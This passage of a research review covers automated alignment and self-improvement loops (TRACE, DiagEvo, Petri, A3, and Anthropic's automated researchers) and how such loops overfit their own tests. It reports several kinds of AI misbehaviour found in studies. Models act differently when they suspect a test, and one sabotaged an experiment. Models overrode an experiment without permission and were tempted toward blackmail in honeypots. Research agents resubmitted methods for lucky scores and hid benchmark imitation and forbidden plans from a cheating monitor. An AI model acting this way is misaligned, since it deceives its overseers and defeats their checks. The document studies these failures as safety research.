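TRACE keeps a skill if the gap is at least 20 percentage points and the coverage at least 10 per cent. Suppose 50 of 60 failures needed a skill and 25 of those lacked it, while 30 of 40 successes needed it and 6 of those lacked it. The skill was lacking in 50 per cent of the failures that needed it and 20 per cent of the successes that needed it, so the gap is 30 points. The coverage is 25 out of 60 failures, or 42 per cent, so the skill qualifies. By TRACE's definition, a task can't be solved without a skill it needs, so the six successes labelled as lacking the skill must be labelling errors. Subtracting the rate among successes helps to remove faults that the labelling model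 reports in good and bad attempts alike.

For each qualifying skill, another model writes an environment with the same tools as the benchmark but invented customers and records. GRPO then trains a separate *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, for each environment. At the start of a new task, the original model picks the adapter that seems most relevant.

Kang and colleagues tested this on 164 airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The diagnosis identified four skills: reasoning about structured data, finishing tasks with several steps, checking that a request is allowed, and calling tools precisely.

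| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 32.9% |
| GRPO on the benchmark itself | 37.8% |
| GRPO on general tool-use environments | 38.4% |
| Descriptions of the diagnosed skills in the prompt, with no training | 39.6% |
| Practice on one diagnosed skill | 40.3% |
| One adapter trained on all four skills | 40.9% |
| TRACE, with four separate adapters | 47.0% |

The diagnosis was useful even without training, since putting optimised descriptions of the skills in the prompt added 6.7 points. Training one adapter on all four skills did only slightly better. The last 6.1 points of the 14.1-point gain came from keeping the adapters separate and choosing between them, so diagnosis can't be credited with the whole gain.

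It is also unclear how far the gain extends beyond these tasks. Kang and colleagues used τ²-Bench both to diagnose failures and to measure success, and they don't describe using separate tasks for each. The practice environments use new data, which limits memorisation. But the instructions for choosing an adapter recommend the one for checking rules when customers are "frustrated, stressed, or disappointed" with a product, which looks like a pattern learned from this benchmark. Direct training and the prompt method also used the benchmark, so the comparison with them is fairer than the raw gain. In a later version of TRACE, Kang and colleagues combine the adapters in one model and report gains of 15.3 points on τ²-Bench and 15 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, which are 8.6 and 8.4 points more than the best competing methods.

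### A running record of errors

*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents DiagEvo, which finds failures in mathematics without a benchmark or an answer key. A generator writes questions, the learner answers each one 12 times, and the most common answer serves as the key. A separate model with 4 billion parameters then compares a failed attempt with one that reached that answer and describes where their reasoning first differs.

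In one example, the learner had to solve log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. Two attempts found the same pair of candidate solutions, but only one checked them against the requirement that x be greater than 5. DiagEvo recorded the cause as a missing check after an algebraic step, and the generator wrote new questions that required such checks. One was to solve √(x + 6) = x. The learner at first accepted both 3 and −2, but later tried −2 in the original equation and rejected it. DiagEvo marks a cause as mastered and stops targeting it once the learner's answers to questions about it agree with one another at least 70 per cent of the time on average. Agreement for this cause rose from 48.2 to 75.0 per cent.

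DiagEvo doesn't target known errors all the time, because it would then discover few new ones. The share of questions that the generator writes freely is:

free share = 1 ÷ (1 + F ÷ (k × F₁))

F is the number of failures recorded against causes the learner has not yet mastered, F₁ is its value after the first round, and k is a constant. With k = 1, half the questions are free when F equals F₁, and two thirds are free if the learner masters enough causes to halve F.

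An 8-billion-parameter learner's average on five maths benchmarks rose from 63.4 to 72.3 per cent. A version that wrote all its questions freely reached 69.5, so the error record accounts for about 2.8 of the 8.9 points gained. A version that always targeted known errors reached 70.1. The strongest competitor, DARC, reached 71.1 using outside documents. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter diagnostic model with a 235-billion-parameter one added only a point, which suggests that finding these errors doesn't take an especially strong model.

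Performance peaked in the fifth round and slipped to 71.4 by the seventh. Wei and colleagues used 600 questions with known answers to choose which version to keep, so DiagEvo relied on an external check to decide when to stop.

Its main weakness is that the learner's answers can agree and still be wrong. If the learner accepted −2 every time, its answers would agree and DiagEvo would mark the error as mastered. Wei and colleagues had people verify the answers to 200 generated questions. After the fifth round, the trained learner's majority answer was right on 75 per cent of them, compared with 65 per cent for a learner trained without the error record and with a looser filter on questions. When the majority is wrong, the "failed" attempt may be the correct one, and the diagnosis may then describe good reasoning as a mistake.

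### Misgraded, recognised and unimagined failures

Behavioural auditors have no answer key either, and depend on an LLM judge. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.86 with those of Claude Opus 4.1, their best judge. They had refined the judge's instructions by studying its earlier mistakes, so agreement may be lower on new kinds of behaviour. When models judged the same transcript repeatedly, GPT-5's scores varied much more than those of the Claude models, although a consistent judge can still be wrong. Results also depend on which model conducts the conversation. When GPT-5 played the user, it barely brought out one planted quirk, a growing peppiness, and the gap between the quirky and ordinary models was about 1 point out of 10, compared with about 6 when other models played the user.

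A bigger problem is that models can recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two sources of clues that reveal a test. One is the simulated environment, where tools may give inconsistent results or a user may behave implausibly. The other is the task itself, which may combine an unusual amount of authority with access to sensitive information. Developers can remove the clues in the environment, but the test often depends on the clues in the task.

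Petri 2.0 added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and its developers also rewrote many seed instructions. Together these changes reduced how often Claude models said they were being tested. The median reduction was 47.3 per cent, which would lower a rate of 40 per cent to about 21. A model may also suspect a test without saying so, and Anthropic has no firm evidence on how much that fell. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also removed most of the clues in the environment, but when it asked models directly, they could still reliably tell its alignment tests from harmless records of real use.

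Making scenarios more realistic can also make models look better behaved than they are. Some models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative in the more realistic Petri scenarios, but the developers found from the transcripts that some had missed the chance to misbehave because it now came later and among more routine material. Models that suspect a test also don't always behave well. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sabotage scenario might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs, and it secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12, compared with 4 of the other 8.

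Making tests more realistic doesn't help find failures that nobody thinks to look for. Applicants for a grant on Manifund, a site for funding research projects, argue that Petri makes it easier to explore scenarios people suggest but doesn't discover new categories of failure. They describe the usual practice of finding a bad behaviour, writing a test for it and training until the model passes as "whack-a-mole". The applicants had an interest in making this argument because they were seeking money to build a better auditor, but *AuditBench* supports part of it. Investigators with no special tools often missed behaviours that depended on context. Anthropic, which also used Petri to check the work of its automated alignment researchers, describes such evaluations as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

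### Training on the audit

A diagnostic can measure a failure or supply the training data to fix it. If the same kind of scenario does both, a lower failure score may mean only that the model has learned how to behave in that kind of scenario.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 with three *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The model had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The team generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained on the responses in which the model resisted. They also tried a quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

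| Additional training data | Amount (tokens, or pieces of text) | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, model resists and reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

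The models in the last two rows have the same honeypot score but behaved differently on other evaluations. Training on scenarios similar to the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice used about a twenty-eighth as much data and scored best of the models compared on a broader alignment assessment. But the advice data needed more than a difference from the test to work. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, the honeypot rate was 19 per cent.

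All these models started from Claude Sonnet 4, so the comparison is fairly clean. But the team used the honeypots to compare many datasets, so even for the advice data they were a validation set rather than a held-out test. The broader assessment is better evidence that the gains carried over. Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on scenarios like the honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't train on such scenarios. This comparison is weaker because the two models differ in many other ways.

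The improved methods didn't prevent every kind of misbehavior. Anthropic has used them for every model since Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved on the original honeypots. In the later scenario about the disputed experiment, all five Claude models tested sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Opus 4.7 did so in 2 of 20 runs and Opus 4.6 in 13. None of the models hid any interference. The applicants on Manifund cite this follow-up research as proof that the methods failed on quite similar scenarios. That claim is too strong for this scenario, because openly overriding a colleague is a different and milder failure than blackmail. Still, a low blackmail rate plainly didn't mean that a model would avoid it.

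Publishing a test can also unintentionally turn it into training data. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail research, so those models could not have been trained on descriptions of the scenario. Later models could have been, and Lynch and colleagues have put all 240 transcripts of the disputed experiment online.

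## What happens when the whole loop is run on alignment failures?

For *Teaching Claude Why*, people designed each dataset, trained on it, studied the results and tried again. In two systems from Anthropic's fellowship programme, agents do most of this work. A3, released in March 2026, writes both the training data and the tests for one failure at a time. The automated alignment researchers of August 2026 invent training methods as well, but people chose their tests.

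### From one bad answer to a trained model

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) starts from a single example of a model behaving badly. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the learner answers Canberra, the user insists it is Sydney, and the learner apologises and agrees. This is *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. A model describes what in the conversation caused the failure, and its description becomes the first hypothesis. An agent then proposes more hypotheses, each at most two changes away from an existing one. It might move the dispute from geography to medicine, or have the user cite a teacher.

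For each hypothesis, the system uses Bloom, the tool that invents scenarios to provoke a given behaviour, to write 20 queries that should cause the failure and 20 harmless counterparts. In the harmless counterparts for sycophancy, the learner's first answer was wrong and the user is right to object, so a learner that passed the harmful queries by never changing its mind would fail all of these. Before each new round, the agent sees how often the learner has failed on the earlier hypotheses and how often it has resisted when it shouldn't. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses produce 2,000 to 2,400 queries.

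The system puts about 70 per cent of this material into a training set, 20 per cent into a validation set and 10 per cent into an "out-of-distribution" test. Training and validation queries come from the same hypotheses. The test uses hypotheses that the learner never trained on, and the agent may reserve the most complicated or unusual ones for it.

Another agent trains the learner by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the learner practises reproducing good answers. The agent chooses the learning rate, the size of the adapter, the weight of each hypothesis, and how much ordinary training data to mix in so that the learner keeps its other skills. Over 30 rounds, it trains the learner, reads the results and adjusts its choices. It aims for a failure rate below 5 per cent, a loss of no more than 1 per cent on general benchmarks, and as few wrongly resisted queries as possible. Claude Sonnet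 4 grades the answers, following instructions that state what a good answer to each query would do.

Zhang and colleagues tested A3 mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. On A3's own out-of-distribution test, the trained model gave in to a mistaken user 5.3 per cent of the time and wrongly resisted 1.1 per cent of the time. On an outside sycophancy benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, the model's failure rate fell from 68.0 to 42.0 per cent.

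Overfitting is a difference between gains, so measuring it requires the untrained learner's failure rate on both sets of questions. Subtracting 5.3 from 42.0 would not measure it, because these are failure rates on different questions with different scoring, and the outside questions may be harder for any model, trained or not. The behaviours tested may also differ, since A3's data consists mainly of users disputing a factual answer, while Sharma and colleagues also test whether a model's feedback flatters the user.

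Even so, after training the learner rarely failed A3's tests but often failed someone else's. An agent that saw only the 5.3 per cent would have had little reason to continue and little left to train on. The out-of-distribution test could easily miss the remaining failures, because all its hypotheses came from the same example through small changes, and the same tool produced the queries and the same judge graded them. It also wasn't always harder than the validation set. On jailbreaks that combine several tricks in one request, a simpler method failed on 19 per cent of the validation queries but only 12.7 per cent of the out-of-distribution ones.

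A3's improvements, however, also showed up on outside tests. The 26-point fall on the outside benchmark is far larger than the margins of error of about 2.5 points. On an outside test of political neutrality, the learner's score rose from 45.7 to 70.4 per cent, and its scores on two general benchmarks barely changed.

Results were much weaker on a second learner, Llama-3.1-8B. The settings that Zhang and colleagues had tuned by hand for Qwen cut Llama's score on a general knowledge benchmark from 46 to 12 per cent. A3's agent avoided this drop by making 85 per cent of the training data ordinary material. That left little room for the safety data, and the sycophantic failure rate fell by only just over 2 points.

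### Agents that invent the method

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten failures to fix, one at a time. The failures include sycophancy, lying under pressure, reward hacking, and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading. For each failure, the team picked a learner with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

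Four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents begin each run by surveying the research literature. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents, working in parallel, then each read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, search the web, rank a few ideas and write up the best one as a short paper. The paper describes the training objective, data and settings. The system freezes the paper before training so that the agent can't rewrite its reasoning to suit the result.

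One monitoring model reads the agent's code and blocks methods that use benchmark data or copy answers from Claude or any larger model. Another monitor checks that the code does what the paper describes. If both approve, the method trains the learner for about 30 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor. A separate program scores the trained learner and shares the result with all five agents. The agent then starts a new session with a file of notes on what it has tried. This continues for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising, and yields roughly 150 scored methods for each failure.

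The agents optimise three to five public benchmarks per failure. They can see the names of these benchmarks and the learner's starting scores, but not the test questions. Another benchmark is hidden in files that the agents' account has no permission to read.

For each optimised benchmark, the scoring program calculates how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (trained score − untrained score) ÷ (perfect score − untrained score)

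If a method raises a score from 0.60 to 0.96, it closes 0.36 of a gap of 0.40, or 90 per cent. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions: multiply them together and, for three benchmarks, take the cube root. Here are three invented methods:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
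| Method B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Method C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

An ordinary average ranks method A first, although A hardly changes the result on benchmark 3. The geometric mean ranks B first and gives C a score of zero. In one real run on sycophancy, the best method closed 41.0 per cent of the gap on a benchmark about feedback but only 1.5 per cent on one about personal disputes, and its overall score was 6.0 per cent.

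However, the geometric mean magnifies luck on the weakest benchmark. Suppose benchmark 3 has 200 questions, about the average here, and the untrained learner gets 80 right. Method A's fraction of 0.05 means the trained learner gets 86 right. Six more lucky answers would double the fraction and raise the overall score from 0.34 to 0.43.

### How far the gains carried over

The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained learner on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had made no real difference there, the chance of ten wins out of ten would be 1 in 1,024.

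The hidden benchmarks are fairly similar to the optimised ones, though. Chen and colleagues chose them to test the same mechanism in a different setting. For deception, both the optimised tests and the hidden benchmark measure lying under pressure rather than, say, lying on instruction. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden test was a reserved part of a benchmark that the agents were already optimising.

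For each failure, the team then picked the leading method with the best hidden score, which made the hidden benchmark a validation set for the next two tests. When they applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, the gains on the hidden benchmark persisted. They also ran Petri audits, which were a proper held-out test because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods. In these audits, the trained learners did better than the untrained ones on almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

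For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from across the leaderboard. The judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, with lower scores indicating safer behaviour.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained learner | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
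| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in the audit came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard, with almost none from there to the top. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or the small learners may have been close to their limit. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish these explanations from small but steady gains. The lowest-ranked method for deception had a slightly positive benchmark score but left the learner worse than it was without training.

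The winner on deception closed about 82 per cent of the benchmark gap, but it improved the audit score by only 1.8 of the 6.5 points between the untrained learner and the safest possible score. The scales aren't equivalent, since the audit score reflects the worst moment of an adversarial conversation. Even so, the learner had little left to gain on the benchmarks when it still showed plenty of deception in the audit, much as in A3. Prompt injection showed no such discrepancy, and its audit score improved by 6.6 of a possible 7.7 points.

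Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When one team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0 per cent on a second benchmark and made the learner worse on a third (−11.9 per cent).

Chen and colleagues repeated this on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimising for a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69, 24 and 79 per cent of the gap on the three benchmarks. They then tested each team's winner on three benchmarks that the team had not optimised for, and the average change from the untrained learner was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams. The agents never saw a test question in any of these runs, so hiding the questions doesn't prevent overfitting. A search can still find training that suits one benchmark's style of request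 and way of grading.

A model can also score well on a single jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything. On two of the three benchmarks, methods that the team rejected for refusing harmless requests closed 80 and 95 per cent of the gap, compared with 29 and 43 per cent for the accepted methods. One rejected learner complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests.

The gains came with some loss of capability, which the summaries understate. Anthropic describes the fixes as improving the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". But the capability check was loose. It rejected a method only if the learner's 95 per cent confidence interval on a benchmark of knowledge, maths or instruction-following lay entirely below the original's, so a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each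 drop is within its margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain why all ten fell. The paper's phrase, "largely preserving", is more accurate.

### Did the agents do better than people?

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research and a paper on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures people chose to work on, the best agent method beat the best human one, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass it. On deception, the human ideas closed 20 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 85 per cent for the agents' best methods over several runs.

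The people had to submit their ideas without trying them, while the agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, a problem that a trial run would often reveal. Taking the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates the agents' performance. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and propose that agents find promising methods for people to refine. The result is evidence that running many quick trials works well, but only weak evidence about whether agents have better ideas.

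For deception, the two sides' best ideas were much the same. Both trained the learner to answer under pressure as it would without it, using its own honest answers as the targets. The agent's version added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so the learner couldn't pass by contradicting everything. Agents generally stayed close to the literature. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the learner on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique.

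Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't help either. Thirty runs that started from one did about as well as 30 without one. In another experiment, each of the five agents on a team received a different human idea, but within about 20 methods they had converged as much as any other team.

The freedom to change the training objective made a large difference in one case, sycophancy. Agents that could use only supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0 per cent of the gap with public datasets and 4.5 per cent with any data they chose to generate. Adding one kind of term to the loss raised this to 18.7 per cent. The term penalises differences between the learner's probabilities and those of a frozen copy, which might, for instance, answer the same question without the user's pressure. With no restrictions, agents reached 26.4 per cent. They often used *activation steering*, which pushes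 a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, to make the frozen copy less sycophantic before the learner imitated it.

Each of these figures comes from a single run, and the team scored the methods only on the benchmarks that the agents were optimising. But the difference between 26.4 and 4.5 is large, and the agents limited to supervised fine-tuning on their own data tried more methods than any others. In similar experiments, removing the shared results or the literature survey made smaller differences, which Chen and colleagues found were less than the variation between repeats of the same run.

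### What the cheating monitor caught

After the runs, a model read the records of all 1,601 proposed methods, including the agents' reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever looked suspicious. It confirmed cheating in 39 records, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format and tried to hide this from the monitor. In 8, an agent disguised a forbidden plan in its proposal. Some records fall into more than one group.

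Only one of these attempts reached the top three of a leaderboard, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked well. None became a reported result. The hidden benchmark partly protects against both luck and imitation, because a lucky score on one set of questions doesn't raise the score on another.

The 39 cases are only the ones the monitor caught. The monitor relied partly on agents writing down their intentions, and the same model that did the research also confirmed the cases. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs.

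### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In these experiments, a strong model repaired much weaker ones. Developers may eventually need the reverse, with today's model helping to align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives a model. The two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

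Sonnet could write training data but not change the training method. It worked on all ten failures together, and its score came from a Petri audit instead of public benchmarks. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best contained around 2,400 examples from simple templates and public sources, and closed 65 per cent of the gap between the early version's audit score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72 per cent.

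Anthropic calls this dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure. That figure isn't in the paper, which compares the dataset with two published alignment pipelines that used about 125 and 580 times as many examples. None of these comparisons is fair, because Sonnet's data had to fix only ten measured failures in a model that had already received some alignment training.

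A more serious problem with comparing 65 and 72 is that Sonnet kept whichever data scored best on the audit, while the released model hadn't gone through this search. Chen and colleagues report no test of Sonnet's version outside the audit. They did reject datasets that made any of the ten failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to recognise a test. In similar runs on two large open models, the judge scored refusal and test recognition from the same audit conversations, so those checks aren't independent evidence.

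The refusal check was necessary. On one of the open models, which has 32 billion parameters, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejections, 69 were for refusing too much. Without the check, the agents would have more than doubled the score, partly by making the model less useful.

There is less reason to trust the check on test recognition. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that the released model talked about being tested more often than recent Claude models did, while the Petri data suggested the opposite. He adds that Anthropic seemed confident the Petri result was wrong. If Petri can miss such a difference between released models, it could also miss one between two versions in this experiment.

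Anthropic also assessed the released Opus 4.8 using reports from pilot users, automated monitoring of its use inside the company and a review of its training data. None of this evidence covers Sonnet's version.

Indirect evidence is mixed on whether the gains carry over to other tests. Methods that agents found on small models carried over from benchmarks to Petri, which shows that such a search can find real improvements. An audit that covers ten failures in invented scenarios is also much more varied than a single benchmark, so at least some of the gain probably carries over. But training on scenarios like the honeypots had barely improved Claude Sonnet 4 on separate audits. Chen and colleagues did not run the obvious check of testing Sonnet's version on the public benchmarks from the main experiment, although many of those are probably too easy for a model this capable. They also did not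 test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Errors that reviewers would miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) consider what would happen if this arrangement continued, with each generation of AI agents producing the evidence that the next is safe. They argue that people could end up confident in a dangerous model even if the agents aren't *scheming* (pursuing a hidden objective).

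The argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding what an honesty test implies about a model's behaviour in situations where a lie would be catastrophic. Nobody can safely create such a situation, so researchers have to measure something else and judge how relevant it is. If people make systematic mistakes in that judgement, agents trained on human approval will learn them.

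Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect an agent's errors in alignment research to be harder to find than a person's. Training on approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can read the name. They produce far more work than people can review carefully, and their arguments may eventually become too difficult for people to follow.

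Even if each study is sound, the overall conclusion could be wrong, because the studies' errors may be related. Suppose ten studies would each miss a scheming model 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about 6 times in a million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work, and would all fail if it were false, a 5 per cent chance that it is false means at least a 5 per cent chance that they all miss the model. That is more than 8,000 times the chance with independent errors. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions. In the August experiments, versions of Claude proposed the methods, monitored the code and judged the audits.

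The argument is plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss an agent's errors compared with a person's. Their examples of mistakes by current models include false proofs and cheating on impossible coding tasks, and they accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Jan Leike is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*, and expects the transition to be gradual enough for safeguards to develop alongside it. Leike reports that Claude already writes almost all of the research code for Anthropic's alignment work and reads most of the transcripts. But Leike also thinks that tasks without clear criteria, such as judging which research is worth doing, could become the bottleneck.

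Chen and colleagues reply that their own experiments avoid the problem because they use tests fixed in advance, rather than "open-ended human judgment", to decide which methods succeed. The version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, more bluntly credits "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human".

Benchmark scoring solves a narrow problem well. An agent can't raise its score with a persuasive write-up, and wrong reasoning about why a method works doesn't change the score. But people still choose the benchmarks. They inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers from each one before accepting it, and decided how large a loss of other skills to allow. These choices matter a lot. In the jailbreak experiment, agents that optimised a single benchmark made excellent progress on it and almost none elsewhere. Chen and colleagues say that the effect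 of choosing a particular benchmark is hard to foresee. Some of the benchmarks also rely on an LLM judge, which can make mistakes.

The reply doesn't apply where there is no benchmark, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would then have nothing to optimise. A benchmark may be missing because the failure is new, or too rare in weaker models for anyone to have written a test. One remedy they propose is a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic evaluation. A3 already does something close to this, starting from one example. But then an agent writes the measure as well as the method, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that any flaw in such a measure will spread to all the research that optimises it. We know that A3's learner still failed 42 per cent of the time on other sycophancy questions only because Sharma and colleagues had already written those questions.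 For a new kind of failure, no such questions would exist, so researchers would have only the 5.3 per cent figure.

Writing a better benchmark isn't always possible either. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to obtain. Letting a model act with full freedom would reveal the most about its alignment but could also do the most harm. Other failures may appear only when a model works independently for days. An agent that can test 150 methods at half an hour each could test very few at several days each, so Chen and colleagues expect that progress on such failures may be slower than on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

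Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could test their argument. In one, an agent would hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a team of people with AI assistance would try to find them. Another would give non-experts a task that experts can grade reliably, and measure how much closer different review methods bring them to the right answer. Both depend on somebody knowing the truth in advance, as researchers did when they planted faults in models to test auditing tools.

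## Why would a system overfit tests it wrote itself?

A system overfits its own tests when they overstate how much the learner has gained. Luck, narrow tests, mistakes the models share, and long training on an imperfect score can all cause this. None of these requires a model to manipulate its scorer on purpose.

### Measuring the gap

The size of the problem is a difference between two gains:

overfitting gap = gain on the loop's tests − gain on the target behaviour

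Each gain is the difference between the learner's scores on the same questions before and after training. Raw scores from successive rounds aren't comparable if the generator keeps adapting its tasks to the learner. Suppose a loop raises the learner's score from 40 to 70 per cent on the loop's own tests, and from 35 to 45 per cent on the real work. The gains are 30 and 10 points, so the gap is 20 points, and the learner improved on the real work by a third as much as on the loop's tests.

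Measuring the same gain in four ways splits the gap into parts. These numbers are invented:

| How the gain is measured | Gain | Reason for the drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own questions and scoring | 30 | – |
| New questions from the same generator, same scoring | 26 | luck on particular questions (4) |
| The same new questions, scored correctly | 18 | scoring errors (8) |
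| The target behaviour | 10 | questions unlike the real work (8) |

The first drop is overfitting in the usual statistical sense. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes this as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure is a score on a finite set of samples. A loop can measure this drop by itself, just by generating more questions. Measuring the other two drops requires either a better scorer or examples of the real work, which have to come from outside the loop.

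### Luck in choosing the winner

Suppose a loop tries 150 changes to the training method, none of which does anything. Scores vary by chance around the starting score, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. That is about the right size for a test of 600 questions. The chance that all 150 changes gain less than x points is:

Φ(x ÷ 2)¹⁵⁰

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above the mean. The median for the best of the 150 is the x that makes this chance one half. That requires Φ(x ÷ 2) = 0.5^(1/150) = 0.9954, so x ÷ 2 = 2.60 and x = 5.2. The average is slightly higher, at 2.65 standard deviations, or 5.3 points. So the loop will typically record a gain of about 5 points from changes that do nothing.

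The apparent gain from luck grows slowly with the number of attempts. The expected gain of the best of n attempts can't exceed σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. With σ = 2, the best of 10 useless changes appears to gain 3.1 points on average, the best of 1,000 gains 6.5, and the best of 10,000 gains 7.7. These averages assume independent scores. If all the versions answer the same questions, and those shared questions account for half of the variance in their scores, the apparent gain from 150 attempts falls from 5.3 to about 3.7 points.

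Usually some changes do help. Gao and colleagues give the share of the winner's lead that is real when true effects and noise are both normal:

real share = variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + variance of noise)

If true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and noise has a standard deviation of 2, the share of the apparent gain that is real is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. The best of 150 will appear to gain about 5.9 points, of which 1.2 are real. If true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points instead, 80 per cent of the gain is real, and picking the top scorer works well.

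Repeated feedback on the same test makes overfitting much worse. Take 600 true-or-false questions whose answers came from coin tosses, and 150 answer sheets that are also random. The best sheet will score about 55 per cent. Now suppose the loop reverses every answer on any sheet that scored below half, then answers each question by a majority vote of all 150 sheets. After the reversals, the average sheet is right on 51.6 per cent of the questions. The vote combines these small advantages and scores about 65.5 per cent, although it would still get only half of any new questions right. The loop gains these 15 points without seeing the answer key, because each score contains a little information about it.

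Improvement loops rarely use this kind of voting, but they often combine changes that each seemed to help on the same test, which accumulates lucky gains in a similar way. These gains disappear on new questions from the same generator, and statistical methods can estimate their size in advance from the number of attempts and questions.

### Tests that cover too little

New questions from the same generator are no help if the generator never writes about part of the target. Suppose half of the sycophancy that matters consists of giving in when a user disputes a fact, and the other half consists of flattering a user's work. The generator writes only disputes. Training raises the learner's success from 40 to 80 per cent on disputes, while its success on feedback slips from 40 to 35 per cent. The loop reports a gain of 40 points, but the gain on the target is the average of +40 and −5, or 17.5.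 In general, if the tests cover a share c of the target:

gap from coverage = (1 − c) × (gain on the covered part − gain on the uncovered part)

With c = 0.5, this gives 0.5 × 45 = 22.5 points. The gap grows as training succeeds, because training shifts the learner's behaviour towards what the tests contain. If practice on disputes had helped just as much with feedback, there would be no gap, so narrow tests do less harm when the skill they train is general.

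A generator can also produce a narrower range of questions as the loop continues. This happened when Sundaram and colleagues rewarded theirs for medium difficulty. The clearest evidence of narrow coverage is a gain that persists on new questions from the loop but disappears on questions from another source. Chen and colleagues' agents showed much the same pattern when they optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark.

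### Mistakes that author and learner share

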